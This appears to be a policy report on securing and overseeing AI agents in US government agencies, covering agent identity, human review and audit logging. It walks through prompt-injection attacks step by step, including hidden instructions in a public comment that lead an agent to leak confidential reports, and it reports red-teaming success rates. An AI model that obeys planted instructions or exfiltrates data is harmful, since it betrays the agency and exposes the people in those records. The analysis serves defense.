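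Both names have to be specific. If fifty agents share one account, the log will show that an agent acted but not which one. Logs can also be misleading. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, as Zuplo quotes it, describes an agent with excessive rights acting under a trusted identity, which produces "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection".

The analyst named in the log started the task but may not be to blame. An administrator may have granted access to too many folders, or the supplier may have replaced the model the night before.

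### NIST's principles and the Pentagon's missing rule

NIST has gone further on agent identity than on most other agent controls, though its work is unfinished. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security technology, received more than 600 responses to the February concept paper. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles.

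According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the principles give each agent its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The agent must not be able to alter the record of its own actions. To stop confused-deputy attacks, the principles combine several controls, including access decisions based on fixed rules instead of a model's judgment.

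This is close to the overlap rule, and an agency could start designing around it now. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to publish a practice guide with tested examples. In November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

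Agencies have firmer guidance on protecting access tokens. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on 15 September to help organizations avoid exposing them to attackers. The guidelines aren't specific to agents, but an agent's token needs the same protection as an employee's.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a rule on agent credentials. Its September software instruction comes closest. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers may enter non-public information only into AI services that run on the department's systems and are approved for staff use. For proprietary software, the service must also let designated officials audit and monitor its use. These rules don't specify whether an agent on GenAI.mil acts under its user's account or its own, and officials haven't said publicly which design the platform uses.

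On 9 November, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that DISA wanted an industry partner to build a prototype for managing identities, credentials and access across the department. The prototype is part of a move to "zero trust", in which systems check each request instead of trusting everyone inside the network. DISA could use it to give every agent an identity tied to a person's Common Access Card, but it would have to make that a requirement before the design is settled.

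## Hidden instructions in documents, and sensitive information in outputs

Narrow permissions don't protect an agent from prompt injection, since someone can still plant instructions in a document it is allowed to read. Suppose a consumer safety agency asks the public to comment on a proposed rule about ladders, and an AI agent summarizes the comments. Anyone can submit a file, and one person adds a few lines of instructions for the agent in white type on a white page. The official who opens the file sees an ordinary complaint about ladders, but the agent also receives the hidden lines.

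### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the scaffolding joins the developer's rules, the official's request and the text of the comments into one long sequence. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. The developer can label the comments as data, but the label is also just tokens in that sequence.

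In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Engineers fixed that problem by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation. He therefore calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and warns that prompt injection may never be fully prevented.

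OpenAI has said much the same about AI web browsers, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

### Private data, outside content and a way to send

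The hidden lines do limited harm if the agent can only write a summary. They might slant it, but no secret gets out. The risk is much greater if the same agent can open manufacturers' confidential accident reports and send email:

1. The official asks for a summary of the day's comments.
2. The agent opens the hostile file, and the model treats the hidden lines as part of its task.
3. The agent searches the accident reports. The file store allows this, because the agent has permission.
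4. It emails what it found to an outside address, which the mail server also allows.
5. It finishes the summary, and the official reads a normal page about ladders.

In 2025, Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, outside content and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, because the outside content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the agent must be able to send it out.

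This test only covers leaks, so an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. If the agent reads outside content and can delete records, an attacker could use it for sabotage. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, that contained a prompt to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a fix two days later. David C suggests assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

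The official may not find out about the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing email that causes an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent's log would show the tool call, but these logs are often too long and complex for a user to check.

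### How often the attacks work

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on how hard the attackers try.

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's institute for testing AI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests in a simulated office of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the previous October. The best existing hijacking attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used during development. The model is now old, but the jump shows that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that an agent can resist new ones.

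Public competitions bring in more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which Gal, Hendrycks and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS research conference in 2025, covers one with 1.8 million attempted attacks on agents built on 22 models. Over 60,000 of them, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. The researchers then built a benchmark from this data, and its attacks succeeded almost every time against all the agents they tested.

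Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition in which most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so the researchers warn against reading the success rates as measures of security in real use. CAISI helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models "differed sharply" and that more capable ones weren't always safer.

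AI companies also publish results in documents called system cards. The table includes results from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both use attacks collected by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the later competition. Results for two older Claude models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat.

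| Source | Model | Design | Added safeguards | Success per attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five harmful tasks in a simulated office | None described | 57% | 80% within 25 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Live competition | None described | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Live competition | None described | 8.5% | Not reported |
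| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks from Gray Swan | Unclear | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer screen | None | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 selected attacks | None | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,130 attacks | Unclear | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
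| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 selected attacks | Unclear | Not reported | 27.0% within 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | The same 1,810 attacks | Yes | Not reported | 8.5% within 15 |

Newer models resist these attacks much better than their predecessors, but none of the measured rates applies to another agency's system. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both used Gray Swan attacks and allowed 15 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded when the model operated a computer screen. A chatbot's score is also a poor guide to how well an agent will resist attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content worked more often than those typed directly into the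 chat.

Averages also hide how unevenly the risk is spread. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵, or about 38%. Anthropic measured 20%, probably because attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and often succeed in others. The ladder agency can't know which kind its agent resembles until it tests attacks on that agent with its tools and safeguards in place. It should allow many attempts per attack, because a public comment portal lets an attacker keep trying with little effort.

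There is less evidence about Google's Gemini, which was the only model on GenAI.mil until the end of August. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found no published injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, and 16% of them worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a large improvement, but the test didn't cover an agent on GenAI.mil, and no published test appears to.

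### Taking away one ingredient

The most dependable defense is to remove the agent's access to private data, its access to outside content or its ability to send information, because ordinary software can enforce that limit whatever the model does. David C recommends prioritizing such fixed safeguards over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model.

The ladder agency could cut off the agent that reads comments from the accident reports. An official who wanted to compare a comment with a report would then have to open the report herself, or use a second agent that never reads comments. The agency would lose the automatic cross-checking, which may be why it wanted an agent. The separation also fails if she pastes a whole comment into the second agent, because the hidden lines may go with it.

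Keeping outside content away from the agent would make it useless for summarizing comments, though it could suit an agent that works on internal policy. Even then, it is hard to decide what counts as internal, because an agency's own folders are full of text that outsiders wrote, including contractors' reports and email attachments. Help Net Security describes a case called GeminiJack, in which malicious instructions in workplace material such as Google Docs and calendar entries caused the system to send data outside when a search retrieved them.

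If the agent can't send anything, the official has to send each message herself, which takes perhaps a minute. The agency also has to block less obvious ways for information to leave, such as web searches. Hidden instructions could still make the agent distort the summary or damage any records it can edit.

David C likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. Once the agent read a ladder comment, it would have only the rights of a member of the public, who can't open accident reports. It would regain its usual rights only in a new session without the comment. The rule is attractive because it works even if nobody detects the attack, but it rules out any task that needs a comment and an accident report in the same session.

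### Separating instructions from data

Some defenses try to help the model distinguish the user's instructions from outside text. Developers can put markers around outside text, or train the model to prioritize the user's instructions. Both methods are inexpensive and reduce the model's usefulness only slightly. They make attacks harder, but the model still reads everything as one sequence, so a clever enough attack can succeed.

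A stricter method is to keep outside text away from whatever decides the next step. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this kind because some attacks worked across many models with only small changes. In the ladder agency, it could work like this:

1. One model sees only the official's request and writes the plan.
2. A second model, with no tools, reads each comment and fills in a form with fixed choices, such as "supports", "opposes" or "unclear".
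3. Ordinary code checks that each answer is one of the permitted choices and counts them.
4. The first model's plan continues with the totals and never includes the comments themselves.

A hostile comment can still be counted on the wrong side, but it can't trigger a search of the accident reports. The drawback is that the form is less flexible. If forty people mention a hinge that nobody at the agency had heard of, the form has no box for it. A free-text box would capture those mentions, but it would also let hostile text back in unless only a human reads that box.

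### Gateways and lists of permitted destinations

A gateway is software that sits between the agent and everything it communicates with. It can inspect a document before the model reads it and a tool call before it runs. MeriTalk reports that Felipe Fernandez, a Fortinet Federal executive, recommends using a gateway and dividing a job among several agents, each with only the privileges it needs for its part.

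Anthropic's safeguards check traffic at similar points. In some products, one filter looks for hidden instructions in what tools return and another blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The company tested this on 129 browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking at least once in 11 scenarios without the filters, and in none with both. This is impressive, but the company ran the test itself, and with only 129 scenarios tested, attackers could still succeed in about 2% of similar ones.

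Filters don't always help much. When Claude Opus 4.8 operated a computer screen with thinking on, filtering incoming content cut the success rate of attacks only from 7.1% to 5.1%. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Filters also slow the agent down and sometimes block honest material. For example, a filter might stop a comment that complains about "instructions hidden under the label" of a ladder from reaching the official.

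A gateway also misses traffic that doesn't pass through it. Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, told MeriTalk that human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta AI. The company had approved WhatsApp but not Meta AI.

Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi is putting more than 50 government entities under several layers of protection, including monitoring, auditing and the ability to shut a model down. The official in charge gave no test results.

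The agency can also limit where the agent sends information. If the mail system lets the agent write only to the official's address, the hostile comment can't make it send accident reports to a stranger. The agent then can't reply to members of the public, which may matter little for an agent that reads comments but would make one that handles inquiries useless.

Permitted destinations can be unsafe. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which hidden instructions on a documentation page led a coding assistant to send code and a cloud access key to an outside web address. The receiving service was on the product's default list of allowed destinations. Email inside an organization also carries risks. In a demonstration called Morris II, a malicious email caused an AI assistant to write new emails that contained the same prompt and sensitive information.

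The ladder agency should start by removing the comment reader's access to the accident reports and allowing messages only to a fixed list of recipients, then add filters. If the agency relies on filters alone, a single comment with hidden instructions that they miss could expose every report the agent can open.

### Permitted files that add up to something secret

Agents can leak information without any hidden instructions. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. GPT-6 Astra leaked data in 4.3% of the tests, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then gave the models a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's showed no measurable improvement, at 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult, so everyday rates are probably lower.

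An agent can also reveal sensitive information even when it sends its answer to the right person and uses only files that person may open. In November 2026, Garrett Lee of Broadcom's Enterprise Security Group gave a hypothetical military example, which MeriTalk reported. An AI system has access to properly protected data on maintenance schedules, supply chains, equipment readiness and deployments. Someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the system answers with an assessment of military weaknesses that "no single document contained".

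In a hypothetical case, a unit has 20 trucks and needs 16 to deploy. Readiness data lists six as out of service, supply records show that the parts will arrive in 70 days, and the unit leaves in 45. It will therefore deploy two trucks short. The delivery date for the parts reveals little until someone combines it with the departure date.

Lee works for a company that sells security products, and he described no real incident. But his example is plausible, because a competent logistics officer could work out the same thing by hand. An agent does it faster, and the person using it may not realize that the answer is sensitive. The military is also bringing together the kind of data an agent would need to do this. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes the War Data Platform, which collects and organizes logistics and other data from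 across the department. The task force that builds agents with military units uses both this platform and GenAI.mil, though it is unclear whether agents built by ordinary staff can access the platform.

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified national security information, already lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that the separate items don't, and that meets the normal standards for classification. The list of short-handed units could qualify even if every truck record is unclassified.

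The rule depends on somebody noticing that a document needs a higher marking. An officer who spends a week compiling a readiness assessment has time to wonder about its marking, and her supervisor may ask. A clerk who gets the same assessment in ten seconds may paste it straight into an email. If the assessment qualifies as secret, it is already on a system approved only for unclassified information, and perhaps in the chat history and logs.

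Most of the defenses against prompt injection don't help with this. Least privilege doesn't block the answer, because the user is allowed to open all four sources and the task needs them. A gateway that searches for classification markings won't find any, because the agent has just written the assessment and nobody has marked it yet. Limiting where the agent can send the answer at least keeps it from spreading far.

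The agency could run an agent that has both deployment dates and equipment data on a classified network, for people cleared to see its answers. This is a better option than never giving one agent both, which would prevent some combinations but deny planners an assessment they may badly need. Before anyone connects the real data, a planner and a classification specialist could ask the agent thirty likely questions in a sandbox, using made-up units, to find out which combinations need the classified network.

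## Human review and the step-by-step widening of autonomy

A planner who reads a readiness assessment before she sends it may notice that it needs a higher marking, even though no filter flagged it. Agencies rely on people to catch much of what their software misses. But officials use the term "human oversight" for several jobs, each of which catches different mistakes.

### Reading, approving and watching

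The least demanding form of human review is checking a finished draft. The analyst's agent compiles her inspection report, and she reads it and sends it herself. She may catch a wrong total, but she won't see what the agent did while compiling the report, such as opening a folder of disciplinary records.

Alternatively, the agent can stop before each important action and wait for her approval. How much this helps depends on what she sees. A box with only the words "Send email?" gives her almost nothing to check. A better one would show the recipient's full name and office, the attachment, and a note that the southern figures came from last year's spreadsheet. Both arrangements put a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an agent's output or action before it takes effect.

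A supervisor can also let the agent act without waiting for approval, watch what it does and stop it if something goes wrong. Engineers often call this a human "on the loop". It suits fast work, but the supervisor can only react after a fault has happened. If an agent changes a record every two seconds and she needs three minutes to notice a fault, it will have changed 90 records before she stops it.

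| Program | What officials say people do | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Users verify outputs and remain accountable for them | Review of finished drafts |
| FDA agents | Staff validate outputs before using them in official regulatory action | Review of finished drafts |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | People watch the agents work and check the results daily | Supervision and review |
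| Project Griffin, the Army's planned cyber defense agents | Administrators set limits, stop pending actions and reverse completed ones | Mostly supervision |

The GenAI.mil entry comes from the Tinker workshop, where instructors also told staff that commanders keep the authority to decide, according to Highland. Accountability gives users a reason to check but doesn't ensure that they will. The FDA describes its human oversight as "built-in", which could mean a step in the software that staff can't skip or just a rule, which a hurried reviewer could break.

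### The cost of checking 180,000 sessions a week

GenAI.mil users were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week in mid-April, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If someone spent five minutes checking the result of each session, the work would take 15,000 hours a week, or the full working time of 375 people on 40-hour weeks. The five minutes are an assumption, since officials have published no figure for review time.

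| Assumed checking time per session | Hours a week | People working 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,000 | 75 |
| 5 minutes | 15,000 | 375 |
| 30 minutes | 90,000 | 2,250 |

Even 2,250 people is a small number for a workforce of 3 million. If users check their own sessions, each user loses five minutes and no one has to be hired. Review is therefore possible with this many sessions, but independent review is expensive because a separate office would need hundreds of staff who understand everything from travel vouchers to engine maintenance.

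The April count is probably out of date as well. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the number of custom agents at more than half a million, about five times the April figure. Google sells the product, and use may not have grown as much as the number of agents. If sessions also grew fivefold, five-minute checks would occupy 1,875 people.

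A user can easily check a one-page answer about uniforms that links to the regulation in five minutes, but checking a report that draws on forty documents takes far longer if the user has to search them for omissions.

Reviewing all of an agent's work gets harder as agents get faster. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, claims that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Six months is about 130 working days. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, one person would need 13 days to check two days of the agent's output. If the agent worked without a break, more than six people would have to check its work full-time. They could check a sample instead, but then some of the work would take effect without anyone having seen it.

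### How many mistakes people miss

Giving people time to check an AI system's work doesn't help if they miss its mistakes, and experiments outside government suggest that they often do, even in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

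Office work shows a similar pattern. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave Boston Consulting Group consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. About 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with between 60% and 70% of those using GPT-4.

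Many of the consultants accepted a plausible wrong answer from GPT-4 to a problem they could have solved themselves. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably solve that problem. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may also make users less careful, since someone who has read fifty good reports in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. The radiologists saw a wrong suggestion on about one in four X-rays, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most office staff will.

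Neither experiment gives a rate that applies to GenAI.mil. If, for illustration, one session in fifty contained a serious error and users caught half of these errors, about 1,800 a week would get through at April's level of use. The real number could be far lower, particularly if most agents answer simple questions. The Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or quality assessment for the platform's outputs by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

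An agency could run a small test of its own reviewers. It could take 100 reports with known answers, plant one realistic error in each of 20 (a stale column, a wrong surname, a missing cluster of injuries) and mix them into the usual work in a test environment. If reviewers caught 18 of the 20 errors, the agency would have some reason to rely on them for that kind of report. If they caught only eight, it would know that their approval is weak evidence that a report is correct.

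### What the training covers

The Department of War offers free GenAI.mil training to all its employees and says the sessions build confidence in using AI. It has not said how many people have completed them. At Tinker, facilitators taught staff how to write prompts, build agents and understand how models behave. These skills are useful, but someone who writes good instructions can still fail to notice that a folder is missing from the result.

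Confidence may even be the wrong goal. In the consultants' experiment, people given GPT-4 and a short overview of how to use it did worse on the misleading problem than those given only GPT-4. This result comes from one task and one brief overview, so it doesn't show that training backfires in general, but it suggests that a class should make people practice on wrong answers. An hour with ten reports, three of them faulty, would probably teach a supply clerk more about checking than another hour on prompts.

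Army Cyber Command planned a "rigorous" training event for September on what AI can and can't do for its staff, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). The command has also taken a much narrower approach to agents than GenAI.mil has.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command operates and defends the Army's part of the military network, and attacks other networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten civilians and service members under a lieutenant colonel, to build its agents. Eubank told reporters about the group in August. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) says members of the command had visited technology experts on the West Coast, who advised forming a small team with no other job. In about 45 days, the task force created and trained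 agents that imitated human workflows.

Each agent gets a job that a person in the command could hold, such as data engineer, host analyst (who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder) or exploitation analyst. It also gets a job qualification record, the kind of document the Army uses to track whether a trainee can do the job's tasks. The agent then moves through these steps:

1. The task force trains it for its role and has it carry out operations in a sandbox.
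2. It goes on a mission with a human watching.
3. Human operators check the results. If the agent has made a mistake, they show it the right way and it retrains.
4. It works inside the Army's part of the live network, where operators keep checking it.
5. A governance board within the command decides whether it may do a particular task unsupervised.

By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the network every day, and agents on a red team, which attacks the command's own systems to find weaknesses. In October Eubank said the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that hunts for intruders, made up of agents. "Mapped out" may mean only that the roles have been planned, not that all the agents are in use.

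No agent had reached the end of this path by October. Every machine team checked in with its human team daily, and MeriTalk (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that all work still had a human in the loop. In August he had said that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He has also described people as "in and on the loop", so for some of the work people may be monitoring agents more than approving each step.

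The best feature of this arrangement is that the board decides task by task. An agent could qualify to sort alerts alone and still need approval to disconnect a computer. The fixed role also makes the agent's work easier to check, because an experienced host analyst can judge a host analyst's findings whether a person or a program produced them. On GenAI.mil, by contrast, an agent might do any office job, and its maker may be the only person who checks it.

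After an agent is retrained or moved to a new model, though, its earlier successes don't count for much until it passes its old tests again. Eubank hasn't explained whether retraining changes the model itself or only its instructions and examples.

The command has "purposely" avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their running costs. This may give it more control than GenAI.mil has over when its models change. Published tests of the leading models, including the tests of resistance to hidden instructions, therefore provide little information about the Army's agents.

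Eubank said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", and he credited the command's "tight framework", according to The Vanguard USA. This is encouraging, but he did not say how many tasks the agents did or what he counts as straying, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. He also commands the people who build the agents, check them and sit on the board. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the same command is seeking an offensive agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight", so its caution may not extend to all its work.

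Eubank's stated aim is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time." The public doesn't know what an agent must achieve before the board removes a guardrail. Without a standard set in advance, the board could easily give an agent more autonomy because it has been in use for months and people are used to it. A shortage of staff to check the agent's work would also push the board to do this.

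### Project Griffin and the right to respond

The pressure to loosen the rules is strongest where attackers move faster than people. In April, Eubank told reporters that agentic AI he had expected in 12 to 18 months had "arrived today" (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). That spring, the Army asked technology companies how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. Project Griffin, a pilot to build defensive agents, grew out of that exercise.

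The Army already has a monitoring system called Panoptic Junction that looks for malicious activity. Griffin is supposed to add the ability to respond, through software named the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). The requirements reported in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* and DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) suggest that IRON would take in alerts from the Army's sensors and assess which are genuine. If its confidence passed a threshold set by administrators, it would order an existing security tool to act, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic. It would also open a service ticket for every action so that people could trace what it did.

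The Army listed seven kinds of response, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerable software. It wants administrators to have a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have already sent. Undo works well for a firewall block, but it can't recover the hours lost to an outage, such as one caused by a patch that crashes a logistics server or by Kiro's deletion at Amazon.

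Thresholds are hard to set because a reported success rate can mean several things. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that Panoptic Junction detects malicious activity at roughly a 90% success rate. Suppose the network produces 100,000 suspicious events in a week and intruders cause 1,000 of them. If the system correctly classifies 90% of the malicious events and 90% of the harmless ones, it flags 900 real intrusions and 9,900 harmless events. An agent that isolated a computer for every flag would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. If Pugh meant that 90% of the flags are genuine, the agent would be wrong one time in ten.

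This is why IRON has to filter the alerts before it acts, and why its confidence scores need testing. When it reports 95% confidence, it should be right about 95 times in 100. The Army could check this on past incidents before connecting the software to any live system. The Army could then allow a ten-minute firewall block at moderate confidence and require much higher confidence before IRON cuts off a headquarters server.

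An attacker might also trick the agent into disconnecting a healthy Army server by making it look infected, without having to break in. Brian Hermann, who runs cyber programs at DISA, raised a related worry about adversaries hijacking or "poisoning" defensive AI. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* reports that he would move in stages. People would first review and approve response rules that an AI system had written, and later some rules could take effect immediately.

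Approving a rule takes far less time than approving every action. An engineer might spend an hour on a rule that blocks a certain kind of traffic for ten minutes, and the rule might then run 5,000 times. She can test it beforehand on last month's traffic. If she misses a mistake, the rule could repeat it 5,000 times, so new rules should start with a limit on how many times they can run before someone checks the results.

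The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, which is worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The Army hasn't settled which responses the agents may take alone. In August Pugh described agents that respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged open policy and legal questions, as AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports. In October Eubank asked whether "we as humans" are "ready to let the agent actually take action".

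### Whether a person must always be in the loop

Officials at civilian agencies disagree about this too. At a conference in Washington on 21 October, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, citing cutbacks and limited contract support, MeriTalk reports. Rojas, who had argued against giving agents their users' privileges, would let tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

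Phogat's position makes most sense given his agency's work. Border officers decide whether to detain a traveler or seize a shipment, and their files include law enforcement records. If an AI agent wrongly matches a traveler's name to a warrant and acts on it, she may miss her flight or spend a night in custody, and a later correction cannot undo that. An officer can look at her passport, ask a question and notice that the wanted person is thirty years older. Even an officer who misses half the errors spares many people from harm. The traveler can also appeal to the officer, who can explain the decision.

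The arithmetic supports Rojas. If an agent makes 40 tool calls for each report and produces 200 reports a week, approving every call means 8,000 approvals. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 67 hours, more than one person can do in a week. An office with no spare staff would give the task to someone who already has a full-time job, and she would soon be approving calls without reading them. The agency would then formally have a human in the loop but very little checking. Narrow privileges still limit what the agent can do when staff are busy. If the office asks her to approve only the final email for each report and gives her five minutes for each, the 200 reports take about 17 hours, and she has time to read them.

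Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than they seem to. Phogat may have meant that a person must be responsible for each outcome, which doesn't require a person to approve every file search. Rojas wants to limit agents tightly and said nothing to suggest that an agent should detain a traveler.

Phogat's rule fits actions that affect a person's rights or safety, send information outside the agency, or can't be undone. A person should approve each of these, and if the agency can't staff the approvals, its employees should do the work themselves. Rojas's approach fits searching, drafting, sorting help-desk requests and making changes that staff can easily reverse. Griffin's agents could therefore block suspicious traffic on an office network for a few minutes at 2 a.m. and report it in the morning, but they should get a person's approval before cutting off a hospital, even if that means waking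 someone.

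## Monitoring, failure rates and outside audit

Staff rely on the system's records to check what an agent did overnight, or to investigate a complaint about an email that a reviewer approved three weeks earlier. By the time of the complaint, the files may have changed, the analyst may have edited her instructions and the supplier may have replaced the model.

### What an investigator needs from the log

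Suppose the analyst's agent has emailed the quarterly inspection report to the wrong Martin Reyes. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need these records:

| Record | In this case | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| User and task | The analyst started the quarterly report at 9:02 a.m. | Whose request it was |
| Agent version | The sixth version of her instructions, saved the day before | Which instructions the agent was following |
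| Model version | The exact release running that morning | Whether a new model caused the change |
| Inputs | Her request and the three files as they stood at the time | Whether someone has corrected a file since |
| Tool calls | A directory search for "Reyes", then a send command | How the agent chose the address |
| Results | The directory returned two people | Whether the directory or the agent was at fault |
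| Approvals | She approved the email after four seconds, from a box that showed only the name | What she saw when she agreed |

The model guessed badly, but the last row shows that the approval box gave the analyst no way to notice, so the agency should fix the box first.

The log has to record what the model produced, because the agent might pick the other Reyes if it were run again. Keeping a full copy of every input as well would create a second store of sensitive files. If the file store keeps old versions, the log can instead hold a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that shows which version the agent read. The log will still contain names and extracts, so the agency has to restrict who can read it.

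Many systems record only what employees type and the answers they get. According to MeriTalk, Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal argued at the October conference that agencies also need to see the exchanges between an agent and its tools. The wrong address, for example, would appear in the tool call but might not appear in the chat.

Somebody also has to check the log without waiting for a complaint. Software can raise an alert when an agent tries to open a folder it has no permission for, writes to a new outside address or makes ten times its usual number of changes. Too many alerts will cause the same trouble as too many approval requests.

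### Registers, retirement and the stop control

A log records what happened in a session. An agency also needs an agent register, which lists every agent in use with its owner, purpose, data and permissions. If an office discovers that a shared folder contains medical records, the register shows which agents can open it. Without a register, someone would have to search hundreds of thousands of agents on a platform the size of GenAI.mil.

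Nobody could keep such a list by hand. The agent-building tool could create an entry whenever a user saves an agent, and copy the owner, model, data and permissions from the agent's settings. The user would only have to type a sentence about the agent's purpose.

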